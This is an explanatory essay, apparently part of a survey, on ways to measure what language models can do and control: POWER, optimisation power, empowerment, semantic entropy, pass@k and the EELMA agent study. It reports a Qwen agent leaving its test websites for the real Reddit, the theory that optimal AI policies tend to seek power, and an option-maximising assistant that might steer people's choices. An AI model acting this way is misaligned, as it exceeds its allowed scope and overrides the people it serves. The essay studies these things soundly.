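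In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe measure a set's diversity by its members' features. They give each feature a weight and add up the weights of all the features that at least one member has. If being a bus has a weight of 0.9, being a red bus 0.1, being a blue bus 0.1 and being a train 1, we get the same totals as before. The second bus adds only 0.1 because the first already has the feature of being a bus.

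In Ashby's count, two similar signals are either one outcome or two, depending on the observer. A diversity measure allows values in between.

It is hard to say where the distances between outcomes should come from. The colour of a bus makes no difference to most passengers, but matters a great deal to someone whose pass is valid only on red ones. Diversity measures also do not answer Sen's objection, because terrible options, such as prison, exile and hard labour, can be very different from each other.

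### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure called POWER, based on the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They describe a goal by a reward function R, which gives each state a number showing how good it is for that goal. The formula is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

Here s is the current state, and V*(s) is the largest total reward a system starting from s could expect to collect for the goal R. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. The formula subtracts R(s) because the system can't control which state it is already in. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of goals.

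Take a robot in a building with three states. From the corridor it can enter a room or fall into a pit. The door to the room locks behind it, so from the room it can go only to the pit, and it can never leave the pit. It can also stay where it is in any state. Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), which gives POWER directly:

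| Robot's state | States it can choose | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| Room | 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| Pit | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

With this distribution of goals, POWER ranks the three states in the same order as a count does. The main difference is that with POWER, each extra option adds less than the one before, because the robot can use only the best of them.

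Other distributions give results that a count can't. If no goal rewards being in the pit, and the other rewards are as before, then POWER is 0.67 in the corridor, 0.50 in the room and 0 in the pit. The pit no longer adds anything to the robot's options, as Sen would want. POWER can also handle near-duplicates. Suppose the red bus and the blue bus are equally good for nine goals out of ten and have independent values for the tenth. The better of the two buses then has an average value of 0.52, barely above the 0.50 for one bus. The better of a bus and a train with independent values would average 0.67.

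POWER can therefore answer both objections, but only because we chose suitable distributions. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends heavily on this choice. For example, if every goal is to be in the pit, a robot in the pit has the highest possible POWER.

Turner and colleagues respond by considering every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. Suppose one of the three states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. If the reward is in the room, a robot in the room has more POWER than one in the pit. If the reward is in the pit, both can get it, and if it is in the corridor, neither can. So the room has more POWER than the pit in one case and never has less. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that a state with more options, in a precise sense, has more POWER at least as often as it has less, whatever distribution we start with. This gives a reason to prefer options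 in general, but it treats every shuffle as equally important. People don't choose their goals by shuffling, and as Turner and colleagues note, AI designers usually try to specify good rewards.

They also argue that POWER captures some control that empowerment misses. Suppose a traveller chooses between two stopovers and then arrives at one of two destinations. In one country, the stopover determines the destination. In another, she can reach either destination from either stopover. Empowerment is 1 bit in both countries, whether measured over one step or two. But in the second country, she can choose the best stopover and the best destination separately. If each place has a random value between 0 and 1, her average value per stop is 0.67 there, compared with 0.62 in the first country. Counting whole journeys would also distinguish the two countries, since the second allows four and the first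 allows two.

The formula above still has the problem of the safe with a million combinations, because it assumes that the system always finds the best course of action. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about the lottery, where some policy has you pick the winning ticket, but you don't have the power to win. They suggest replacing the best possible policy with the one the system would actually follow for each goal. In another of their examples, an agent could in principle reach any of five final states, and the reward for each state is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, an agent that acts at random scores 0.50, one that knows how to reach three states scores 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 0.83. This version is closer to capability as defined here, because it measures what a system achieves when directed at each goal.

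### Bits of optimisation

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that starts from one result, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We rank all possible outcomes from best to worst according to the system's preferences. Then we find what share of them are at least as good as the one the system achieved:

optimisation power = log₂ ( number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the result ).

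An outcome has 10 bits of optimisation power if 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good. The second-best of eight outcomes has 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. The worst outcome always has 0 bits.

Unlike empowerment, optimisation power depends on success. The model that always gives the next name on the list has full capacity but is never right, so its optimisation power is 0 if all wrong names are equally bad. A correct answer scores 5.64 bits, so Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite averages 1.20 bits with the single prompt and 5.49 bits with the repeated one.

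The number of bits also depends on how we describe the possible outcomes. Opening a safe takes 1 bit if the only outcomes we count are open and closed, but about 20 if we count the million combinations that someone might try. Yudkowsky's definition allows a weighted measure in place of a simple count, and he suggests weighting each outcome by how likely it would be with no optimiser at work. Suppose a garden survives one summer in four without watering. A gardener who keeps it alive achieves 2 bits. In a wetter climate, where the garden would survive nine summers in ten without watering, the same work achieves 0.15 bits.

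It can be hard to know what a system prefers. Yudkowsky argues that we should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so makes our overall description of events shorter. Without this rule, we could claim that a coin flipped 30 times preferred the exact random-looking sequence it produced, and credit it with 30 bits. Describing that preference would require writing out the whole sequence, so our description would be no shorter.

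Even when the preference is known, bits measure an outcome's rank, not its value. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* describes a problem where solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get a solution worth at least 0.99, so another 100 bits can add at most 0.01. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many attempts the system made, and that it doesn't separate intelligence from wealth, which also helps people get unlikely results. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with bits in a single field. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also accounts for the range of problems and the resources used.

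### When more influence means more reward

Under some conditions, we can use influence over outcomes to predict success without knowing the system's goal. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, studied AI assistants that try to increase a person's effective empowerment, which is based on the actions she actually takes. They proved that

√E ≤ (β / e) · J.

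E is the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting less. J is her expected reward, averaged over the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. β measures how strongly she favours better actions, and e is about 2.718. For example, if E is 0.04 nats and β is 2, J is at least 0.27.

The proof has two main steps. Over a long enough period, a person's actions can't reveal more about the future than about her goal. And her actions reveal her goal only to the extent that she chooses actions that serve it better than random ones would. A lot of influence over the future therefore implies a certain amount of reward. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone with little influence can still get a high reward if she is lucky.

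The theorem assumes that the person can reach every state, that she chooses better actions more often according to a particular formula, and that the period is long. Its most restrictive assumption is that rewards are spread evenly over states, so before we learn her goal, every state is equally likely to matter. Myers and colleagues say that other distributions need a correction term that gives more weight to the states people are more likely to want.

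Song and colleagues give an example of what this leaves out: one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. If we knew nothing about the offers and gave each a random value between 0 and 1, the best of five would average 0.83 and a single offer 0.50, so five would be better. But if we know that the single offer is worth 0.9 and none of the five is worth more than 0.3, the single offer is better. Assuming an even spread of rewards excludes this kind of knowledge.

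People also sometimes choose to have fewer options. Myers and colleagues mention a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that tried to maximise their options might discourage them from having the child.

Effective empowerment can still be useful when the assumption fails. Myers and colleagues trained an assistant for *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. Players score by serving dishes, so rewards are far from even. In one kitchen, a simulated cook scored 91.33 on average with this assistant and 69.26 with one that acted at random. One likely reason is that effective empowerment depends on what the cook does. She was already trying to make dishes, so her behaviour gave some information about which outcomes mattered. The experiments did not involve real people.

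### What has to come from outside

Suppose one language model can write a thousand slightly different birthday poems, while another can write one, as well as a tax return and a working computer virus. On a simple count of outcomes, the first model scores higher, by 1,000 to 3. The second probably scores higher on a diversity measure, but someone has to decide how different the texts are from each other. POWER requires a distribution of users' goals, and a greetings card company would choose a different distribution from an accountant. Optimisation power requires a ranking of the texts, and a criminal might rank the virus first, while the model's developer would rank it last.

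People who use the simple count avoid these choices only by treating every poem as equally important and equally different from the rest. They also have to decide when two poems differ enough to count separately.

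## Why is counting so hard for language models?

A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, which often has 50,000 entries or more. With 50,000 entries, a reply of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, can take 50,000¹⁰⁰ forms, which is about 10⁴⁷⁰. Specifying one of them takes about 1,560 bits, at log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, per token.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm stores a probability for every sequence of actions, which is infeasible here. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token replies, and many replies are far longer than 100 tokens. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) allowed models up to 16,384 tokens for each answer. With the same vocabulary, the number of possible answers of that length would have about 77,000 digits.

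Researchers ask a model the same question many times and try to work out from the answers what else it could have produced.

### When are two replies the same?

Most of the 10⁴⁷⁰ strings are nonsense, and many of the rest paraphrase each other. In an example from Song and colleagues, two texts might describe the same grid position, one as "x=2,y=1" and the other as "x,y=2,1". A program that counts strings would count these as two states.

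One common solution is to group replies by meaning. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues did this in 2023 with a measure called semantic entropy. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues explain the measure and try to improve it in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. "She was born in Paris" and "Paris is her birthplace" therefore belong together. "She was born in Paris in 1950" goes into a separate group. It entails both of the other answers, but neither entails it, because neither gives the year.

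A second language model usually judges entailment. In the procedure set out in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches. If none does, it starts a new group. The semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ p · log₂ p,

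where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a model answers a question ten times in ten different wordings. Five answers mean one thing, three mean another and two mean a third. The entropy is 1.49 bits, which corresponds to 2.8 equally common answers. If we counted each wording separately, it would be 3.32 bits, or 10 answers.

Researchers use semantic entropy mainly to detect made-up answers, because a model that doesn't know someone's birthplace tends to name a different town each time it is asked. Many distinct answers can thus suggest ignorance. Variety is more welcome in open-ended requests, such as for a riddle or a holiday destination, but mutual entailment is less useful there because two riddles rarely entail each other even if they are nearly the same.

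*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule for such requests, treating two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of replies by hand and trained a small model on 1,000 of them to apply the rule. On the remaining 100 pairs, its judgements matched the human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, and 71% according to an appendix. These errors matter because a single false match makes two distinct answers count as one.

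They then asked each question ten times to each of 20 models, most of them from 2024. GPT-4o gave 2.88 distinct answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Llama 3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, gave 6.74, while Llama 3.1-405B, which has about 400 times as many parameters, gave 3.20. Few people would consider the smaller Llama model more capable, even though it gave about twice as many distinct answers.

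Repeated sampling of this kind measures a propensity, and the models could give more distinct answers than they tended to give. When the three large models tested were asked for a different answer, with their earlier ones left in the conversation, they roughly matched the variety of eight human writers.

The count also depends heavily on the grouping rule. Zhang and colleagues print five replies from GPT-4o to a request for a name for a grey filly. The names are Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The count is five if we compare full texts, four if we compare the spellings of the names, and three if we ignore the space in Silver Mist. Someone who wanted a real alternative might see only two ideas, silver and the moon.

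The same rule for grouping answers can give different counts depending on which answer comes first. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) replaces entailment with a numerical score for similarity of meaning and groups answers that score above 0.75. Suppose answers A and B score 0.8, B and C also score 0.8, but A and C score 0.6. If a program compares each new answer with the first member of each group, it finds two groups when it starts with A and one when it starts with B.

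The rule for what to count can change which model comes out ahead. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models 30,000 times each to name 20 mathematical theorems, and checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites. When they counted only names containing "theorem", ChatGPT-3.5 led Mistral-7B by 868 to 753. When they also counted names containing words such as "lemma", "law" and "formula", Mistral-7B led by 1,313 to 1,266.

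### How likely must a reply be?

The formula that turns a model's token scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, so every string has some chance of appearing unless a tester cuts off the unlikely tokens. Without that cutoff, an untrained network has the same 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies as the best model.

Training changes how likely each reply is. If an untrained network gives all tokens equal probability, it produces a particular 100-token answer once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. A trained model that gives each of those tokens a probability of one half produces it about once in 10³⁰ attempts. In both cases, the answer is too rare for anyone ever to see. A useful count has to include only results that occur often enough to matter, which requires choosing a threshold.

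A popular choice is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers at OpenAI introduced it in 2021 to test Codex, a model that writes programs. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and over 99.99% in 1,000. A benchmark's score is the average of this chance over its problems, for a fixed number of attempts.

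Testers usually draw more than k answers, because a result based on only k is noisy. They count the correct answers, then calculate how often a random choice of k from the full set would include at least one of them. Suppose 2 answers out of 10 are correct. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

Whether a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts counts as an ability depends on whether the user can tell which attempts failed. A programmer with a good automatic test can discard the failures and keep a solution that works. A patient asking for a diagnosis has no such test, so her chance of getting a correct one is still 1%.

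### Does training add abilities or make them more reliable?

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. It was central to the first reasoning models, and many researchers believed it taught the models new ways to solve problems.

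On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the original Qwen2.5-7B model solved 10.2% with one attempt and 69.1% with 256 attempts. After 450 steps of training, it solved 28.3% with one attempt but only 63.9% with 256. In a test on 30 competition problems, the original model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, did widen the range.

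The narrowing is clearest after long training. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, models trained with six different methods all still scored slightly higher than the original model when given 256 attempts, at 96.4 to 97.4% against 96.2%.

Yue and colleagues acknowledged that pass@k becomes uninformative if k is large enough, since even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. They argued that 128 or 1,024 attempts is realistic. They also checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. The original model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems.

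Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) still thought that guessing was the explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat the original, untrained version at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that the original overtook this trained model when only the answer counted. Wen and colleagues' result depends on how well a much smaller language model judged the reasoning, and they confirmed its reliability by hand.

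*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows how often random guessing can succeed over many attempts. In one set of probability problems, the answers took only 30 different values. Someone who picked one of the 30 at random each time would have a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 attempts. The original model solved every problem in this set, but it needed 8,192 attempts.

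Cover@τ is a proposed metric that reports the share of problems a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Consider a model that solves every problem half the time, and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt per problem. If a problem counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the first model scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%. The first model's Cover@τ is 100% at τ = 0.2 and 0% at τ = 0.8, while the second's is 50% at both levels.

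Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 1, the weights are equal. For k = 100, more than 99% of the weight falls on success rates below 5%, so pass@100 barely measures reliability.

On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the original model solved 14.9% of problems at least one time in five, but only 1.1% at least four times in five. After training with GRPO, a common method, the model solved 22.7% and 12.0%. On one of the five kinds, the original model solved many more problems than the trained model when both had a very large number of attempts, but most of those problems no longer counted as solved when it had to succeed on at least 2.5% of attempts.

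Later work supports parts of both views. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with both one attempt and 256, but its method adds a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems. Those gains are consistent with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

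Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation for the narrowing. The losses fall mainly on problems that the original model solves in about 0.2% to 10% of attempts, where the lower limit corresponds to a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Training typically samples a small group of answers to each problem, such as eight. If the success rate is 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied, so the model may stop producing the rare correct solution before training rewards it.

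So the same training can increase or reduce a model's abilities, depending on the threshold. The original model often has more abilities if 1 success in 256 attempts is enough, but the trained model has more if we require success most of the time. The second standard is closer to the definition of capability as reliable success, but the first may be right for a safety tester concerned about an attacker with an automatic checker and plenty of computing power. Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it is less clear how well it applies to the largest models.

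### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers see only what a model does with the prompts, tools and surroundings they try, however many answers they collect. If a harmful behaviour occurs once in a million requests, testers who send 10,000 typical requests have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the public then sends 100 million requests, it will occur about 100 times.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, because the rarest ones don't turn up in their traps. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a solution in 1984, now known as the Chao1 estimator:

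estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂).

S is the number of kinds seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose testers see 40 kinds of behaviour, 20 of them exactly once and 10 exactly twice. The estimate is 40 + 400/20 = 60, so at least about 20 kinds are still unseen.

Kinds seen only once were nearly missed, so if there are many of them, the testers probably missed others. To derive the formula, suppose that each kind turns up at random, on average λ times in a test of this length. The chances of seeing it zero, one and two times are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all kinds gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, f₁² can't be greater than f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two are equal only if all kinds are equally common.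 If some are much rarer than others, the true total is higher than the formula's estimate.

Other estimators give different totals. McCabe and colleagues describe one based on the Good-Turing method, which uses the share of all observations that belong to kinds seen only once. If the 40 kinds came from 100 replies, that share is 20/100, and the estimated total is 40/(1 − 0.2) = 50. They also show that estimates of semantic entropy from small samples, such as the usual ten answers, are too low on average because some meanings have not appeared yet.

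Li and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this method to their lists of theorems. ChatGPT-3.5 had named 868 theorems and ChatGPT-4o only 702, but more of ChatGPT-4o's answers were rare, so its estimated total was higher (1,189 versus 1,064). To check the method, they hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it would contain. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the rest. For the published totals, however, they extrapolated to 100 times as many answers as they had collected.

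The method also estimates only what a model would eventually say in response to one prompt, which may be a small part of what it can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 120 theorems, with an estimated total of 201, while the estimate for Llama 3-3B, a far smaller model, was 1,331. Claude probably kept returning to the same famous theorems when given this prompt, and would have recognised many others if asked about them by name. Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the observed and the estimated counts.

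Chao1 assumes that testers draw behaviours at random and that each kind keeps the same chance of appearing. These assumptions no longer hold when people choose the prompts, because testers looking for dangerous behaviour usually try to repeat anything strange they see. If they repeat each of the 20 behaviours they have seen only once, f₁ becomes 0 and the estimate falls from 60 to 40, although the model is the same. If they instead delete duplicates from their records, all 40 kinds appear once and f₂ is 0, so the formula divides by zero. A standard correction replaces the second term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), which gives a total of 820.

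Some behaviours cannot appear in a given test. An ecologist who sets traps only on the ground won't catch birds that stay in the treetops, and no formula based on the catch can reveal them. Similarly, testing a model without internet access can't show what it would do with it, and a new tool or an unusual kind of prompt may bring out behaviour unlike anything in the earlier results.

Testers can come closer to random sampling by using real requests, but they still have to decide which ones to include. For part of *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. A few users had sent so many prompts that topics such as anime were over-represented, and the researchers removed the excess. They also filtered out inappropriate prompts, which makes sense in a test of variety, though a safety tester would want to keep them.

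## Has such a count been made to work on a language model?

Sampling a model's replies to one question tells us little about what it can do over many steps, such as finding a product on a website and buying it. Systems that choose actions and read the results are called agents. Song and colleagues developed EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), a method for estimating how much influence a language model agent has, and presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. It is the most direct attempt so far to apply Klyubin's idea to language models, and it works in some settings but gives misleading results in others.

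### How EELMA turns text into bits

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a and later reaches state s\*. Its effective empowerment is

E = average of log₂ [ P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s) ].

The average covers the states the agent visits, the actions it chooses there and a later moment picked at random, with nearer moments more likely. For example, suppose an agent on a shop's home page later reaches the checkout 10% of the time overall, but 40% of the time if it clicks on the basket. Each case where it clicks on the basket and later reaches the checkout counts as log₂(0.4 / 0.1) = 2 bits in the average. If the click made no difference, the case would count as 0.

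In a small world, we could estimate these probabilities by counting how often each state follows each action. With text, such a count would treat every rewording of a state as a new one. EELMA avoids the problem in four steps:

1. The researchers give the agent many tasks and record everything it reads and does. They then draw examples from the records, each made up of a text the agent read, the action it took next and a text it read later.
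2. An existing language model turns each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A further small network shortens each list to 32 numbers.
3. Two predictors learn to recognise which later text belongs to which example. One uses only the current text, and the other uses the current text and the action. During training, each has to pick the true later text from a batch of 256, most of which come from other records. Researchers call this a contrastive loss, because the predictor learns by contrasting the right answer with wrong ones.
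4. EELMA takes the score from the predictor that uses the action, subtracts the score from the predictor that doesn't, and averages the difference over all the examples.

After training, the score with the action is roughly log [ P(later text | current text, action) / P(later text) ], and the score without it is roughly log [ P(later text | current text) / P(later text) ]. Subtracting the second from the first cancels P(later text) and leaves the ratio in the formula for E. Each score also contains an error term, and the two errors may not cancel, so EELMA can give negative values even though true empowerment is never below zero.

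Song and colleagues call the measure goal-agnostic because the calculation never uses the agent's goals or rewards, but the goals still affect the score. The information an action carries can't exceed the uncertainty about which action the agent will choose, so an agent that always does the same thing in the same state scores 0, however skilful it is. The researchers get varied actions by giving the agent varied goals, so a different mix of goals could change the score.

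### Two games with known answers

Song and colleagues checked the method on two games in which they could also calculate effective empowerment directly from the exact states. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid with four boxes, which it can push in some versions. The other game is the Tower of Hanoi with four disks, which has 3⁴ = 81 arrangements. The agents read a description of the position and wrote their moves in words.

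EELMA ranked the states in nearly the same order as the direct calculation. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes aside had the most.

The researchers then removed the agents' instruction to reason in writing before each move, and effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent see its last three responses raised effective empowerment from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Agents with more effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward, as Song and colleagues had predicted from the theorem that links the two when rewards are spread evenly over states.

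These values are far below the 2.32 bits for one step on an open grid because they cover only the actions the agent chose, and they measure the trace that one action leaves after several others may have followed it. An agent with 0.19 bits has about 1.14 effective outcomes per action.

In a harder test of EELMA, a small language model reworded the descriptions, so that "Rod A" might become "Tower A" or "Peg A". In Gridworld, the typical error of the direct calculation rose to 0.302 bits, while EELMA's was 0.048 bits. The results for the Tower of Hanoi conflict. In the main table, EELMA's typical error on the reworded descriptions is 0.127 bits. In an appendix, its average estimate falls from 0.223 to 0.025 bits after rewording, while the true average is 0.295 bits. That estimate is 0.27 bits too low, which is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.127 bits unless the two figures weight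 the states differently.

The embedding model also affects accuracy. In the reworded Gridworld, the typical error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits with three embedding models. It was 0.107 bits when the researchers didn't adapt the embedding model to the game, and training failed completely when they let all its parameters change. Ashby's observer had to decide which signals to treat as the same, and in EELMA that depends on the embedding model.

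### Browsing the web

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites built to resemble real ones. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of them: GitLab (a site for sharing code), Reddit (a discussion forum), a shop and the shop's administration pages. They compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit when success takes more steps.

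On GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages, the rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.94, although only four models were tested. On the shopping site, there was no relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the shopping tasks depended on reasoning about prices, so an agent could move around the site easily and still give the wrong answer. When they pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

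The results look weaker still if we ignore speed and simply ask how many tasks the agents completed:

| Site | Model | Tasks completed | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.71 bits |
| Reddit | o3 | 17.1% | 0.39 bits |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.42 bits |
| Shop | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.69 bits |
| Shop | o3 | 15.0% | 0.55 bits |
| Shop | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.50 bits |

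On Reddit, o3 completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini but had slightly less empowerment. In the shop, the models' ranking by empowerment was the exact reverse of their ranking by tasks completed. The values are also hard to compare across sites. GPT-4o completed about 14% of tasks on both GitLab and Reddit, but its empowerment was 0.51 bits on one and 0.71 on the other. This is probably because some websites offer more places to go.

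Qwen did badly at the tasks, but its empowerment was close to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In about 40% of its attempts at Reddit tasks, it left the test site for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. This unwanted browsing raised its empowerment by taking it to many different pages.

### When mistakes count as influence

The clearest failure came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff and use software tools to look up and change records. Song and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. On the airline tasks, which the models passed 28 to 34% of the time, empowerment and reward both rose with model size. Empowerment was 0.59 bits for the smallest model, 0.71 for the middle one and 0.74 for the largest.

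On the retail tasks, where they passed only 3 to 7%, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages. EELMA counted this as influence because the message depended on the call.

Simpler counts of behaviour did worse than empowerment, which had a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward on τ-bench. Visitation entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its visits over many states, had a correlation of −0.71, and the entropy of the agents' actions had −0.54. Each figure is based on only six combinations of model and task type, and a correlation of this size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. There is still good reason to expect negative correlations, because an agent that knows which tool to use makes one call, while an agent that doesn't may try several wrong ones, so the less competent agent can score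 higher on a count of different behaviours.

Empowerment removes part of this problem because it excludes variety unrelated to the agent's actions. But it still counts useless variety that the agent causes, such as error messages and visits to the wrong website. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) describes a similar problem for an agent that can acquire new abilities, where a decoy that does nothing for the agent's goal may raise its empowerment as much as the ability it needs.

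Effective empowerment may be more useful for finding important actions than for ranking models. In another test, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the shop's administration pages. It logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones, although EELMA was given no indication that logging in mattered. The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, where there were only 22 invalid entries. A safety monitor could look for such jumps in effective empowerment without needing a list of dangerous actions in advance.

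### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

Control theory, the branch of engineering about how to steer machines such as aircraft, offers a way to count outputs without estimating information. Engineers ask which states a machine can reach from its current one with some sequence of commands, and they call these states the reachable set. For a language model, the commands are prompts, and the reachable set contains every output that some prompt can produce.

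Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for such prompts. For each short passage from Wikipedia, they chose a target token and looked for a prefix of up to ten tokens that would make the target the model's most likely next token. When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, they succeeded more than 97% of the time with all three models. When it was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens without the prefix, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. When they picked targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, the success rate for Falcon-7b was 46%.

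Falcon-7b's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so that last figure means about 30,400 of them were reachable, or 14.9 bits out of a possible 16. This count is a lower limit, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. It also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Llama-7b has only about 30,000 tokens, so its count would be roughly the same as Falcon-7b's even if every token were reachable. Bhargava and colleagues therefore caution against comparing families of models directly.

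A reachable token is also a weak sign of ability, because a computer search found the prompts and an ordinary user might never think of them. The search tried only single tokens as targets, and there are far too many longer texts to try them all.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, made the problem manageable by measuring one property of a whole reply, such as its length, and dividing the possible values into N bins. They calculated how many replies a tester must sample to be confident of finding every bin that isn't very rare. The chance of missing a bin with probability p in m independent samples is (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the tester needs

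m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and Cheng and colleagues also require at least N samples. Suppose we accept a 5% chance of a miss and ignore any bin that is less than half as likely as it would be if all were equally common. With 10 bins, we need 104 samples. With 1,000 bins, we need about 19,800. Describing replies in more detail quickly multiplies the bins, so Cheng and colleagues suggest a coarse division where possible, even one with only two bins, such as safe and unsafe.

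They then looked for results that a model could reach from at least 90% of a set of opening messages, and called these controllable. Each model saw five worked examples and had up to five turns to get the answer right. When the researchers asked for a string of between 1 and 10 characters, Gemma3-4B covered 8 of the 10 lengths, and the other two models covered fewer. When they asked for sentences with an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. If we divide that range into 80 steps of 0.1 letters, these shares correspond to roughly 49, 14 and 6 distinguishable results.

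The models rank differently depending on the property. Qwen3-4B, the worst at controlling word length, was the only one of the three with full coverage when asked for an odd or an even number. Larger versions of Qwen3 covered more than smaller ones on several tasks. The guarantees apply only to the prompts, property and opening messages that the researchers chose.

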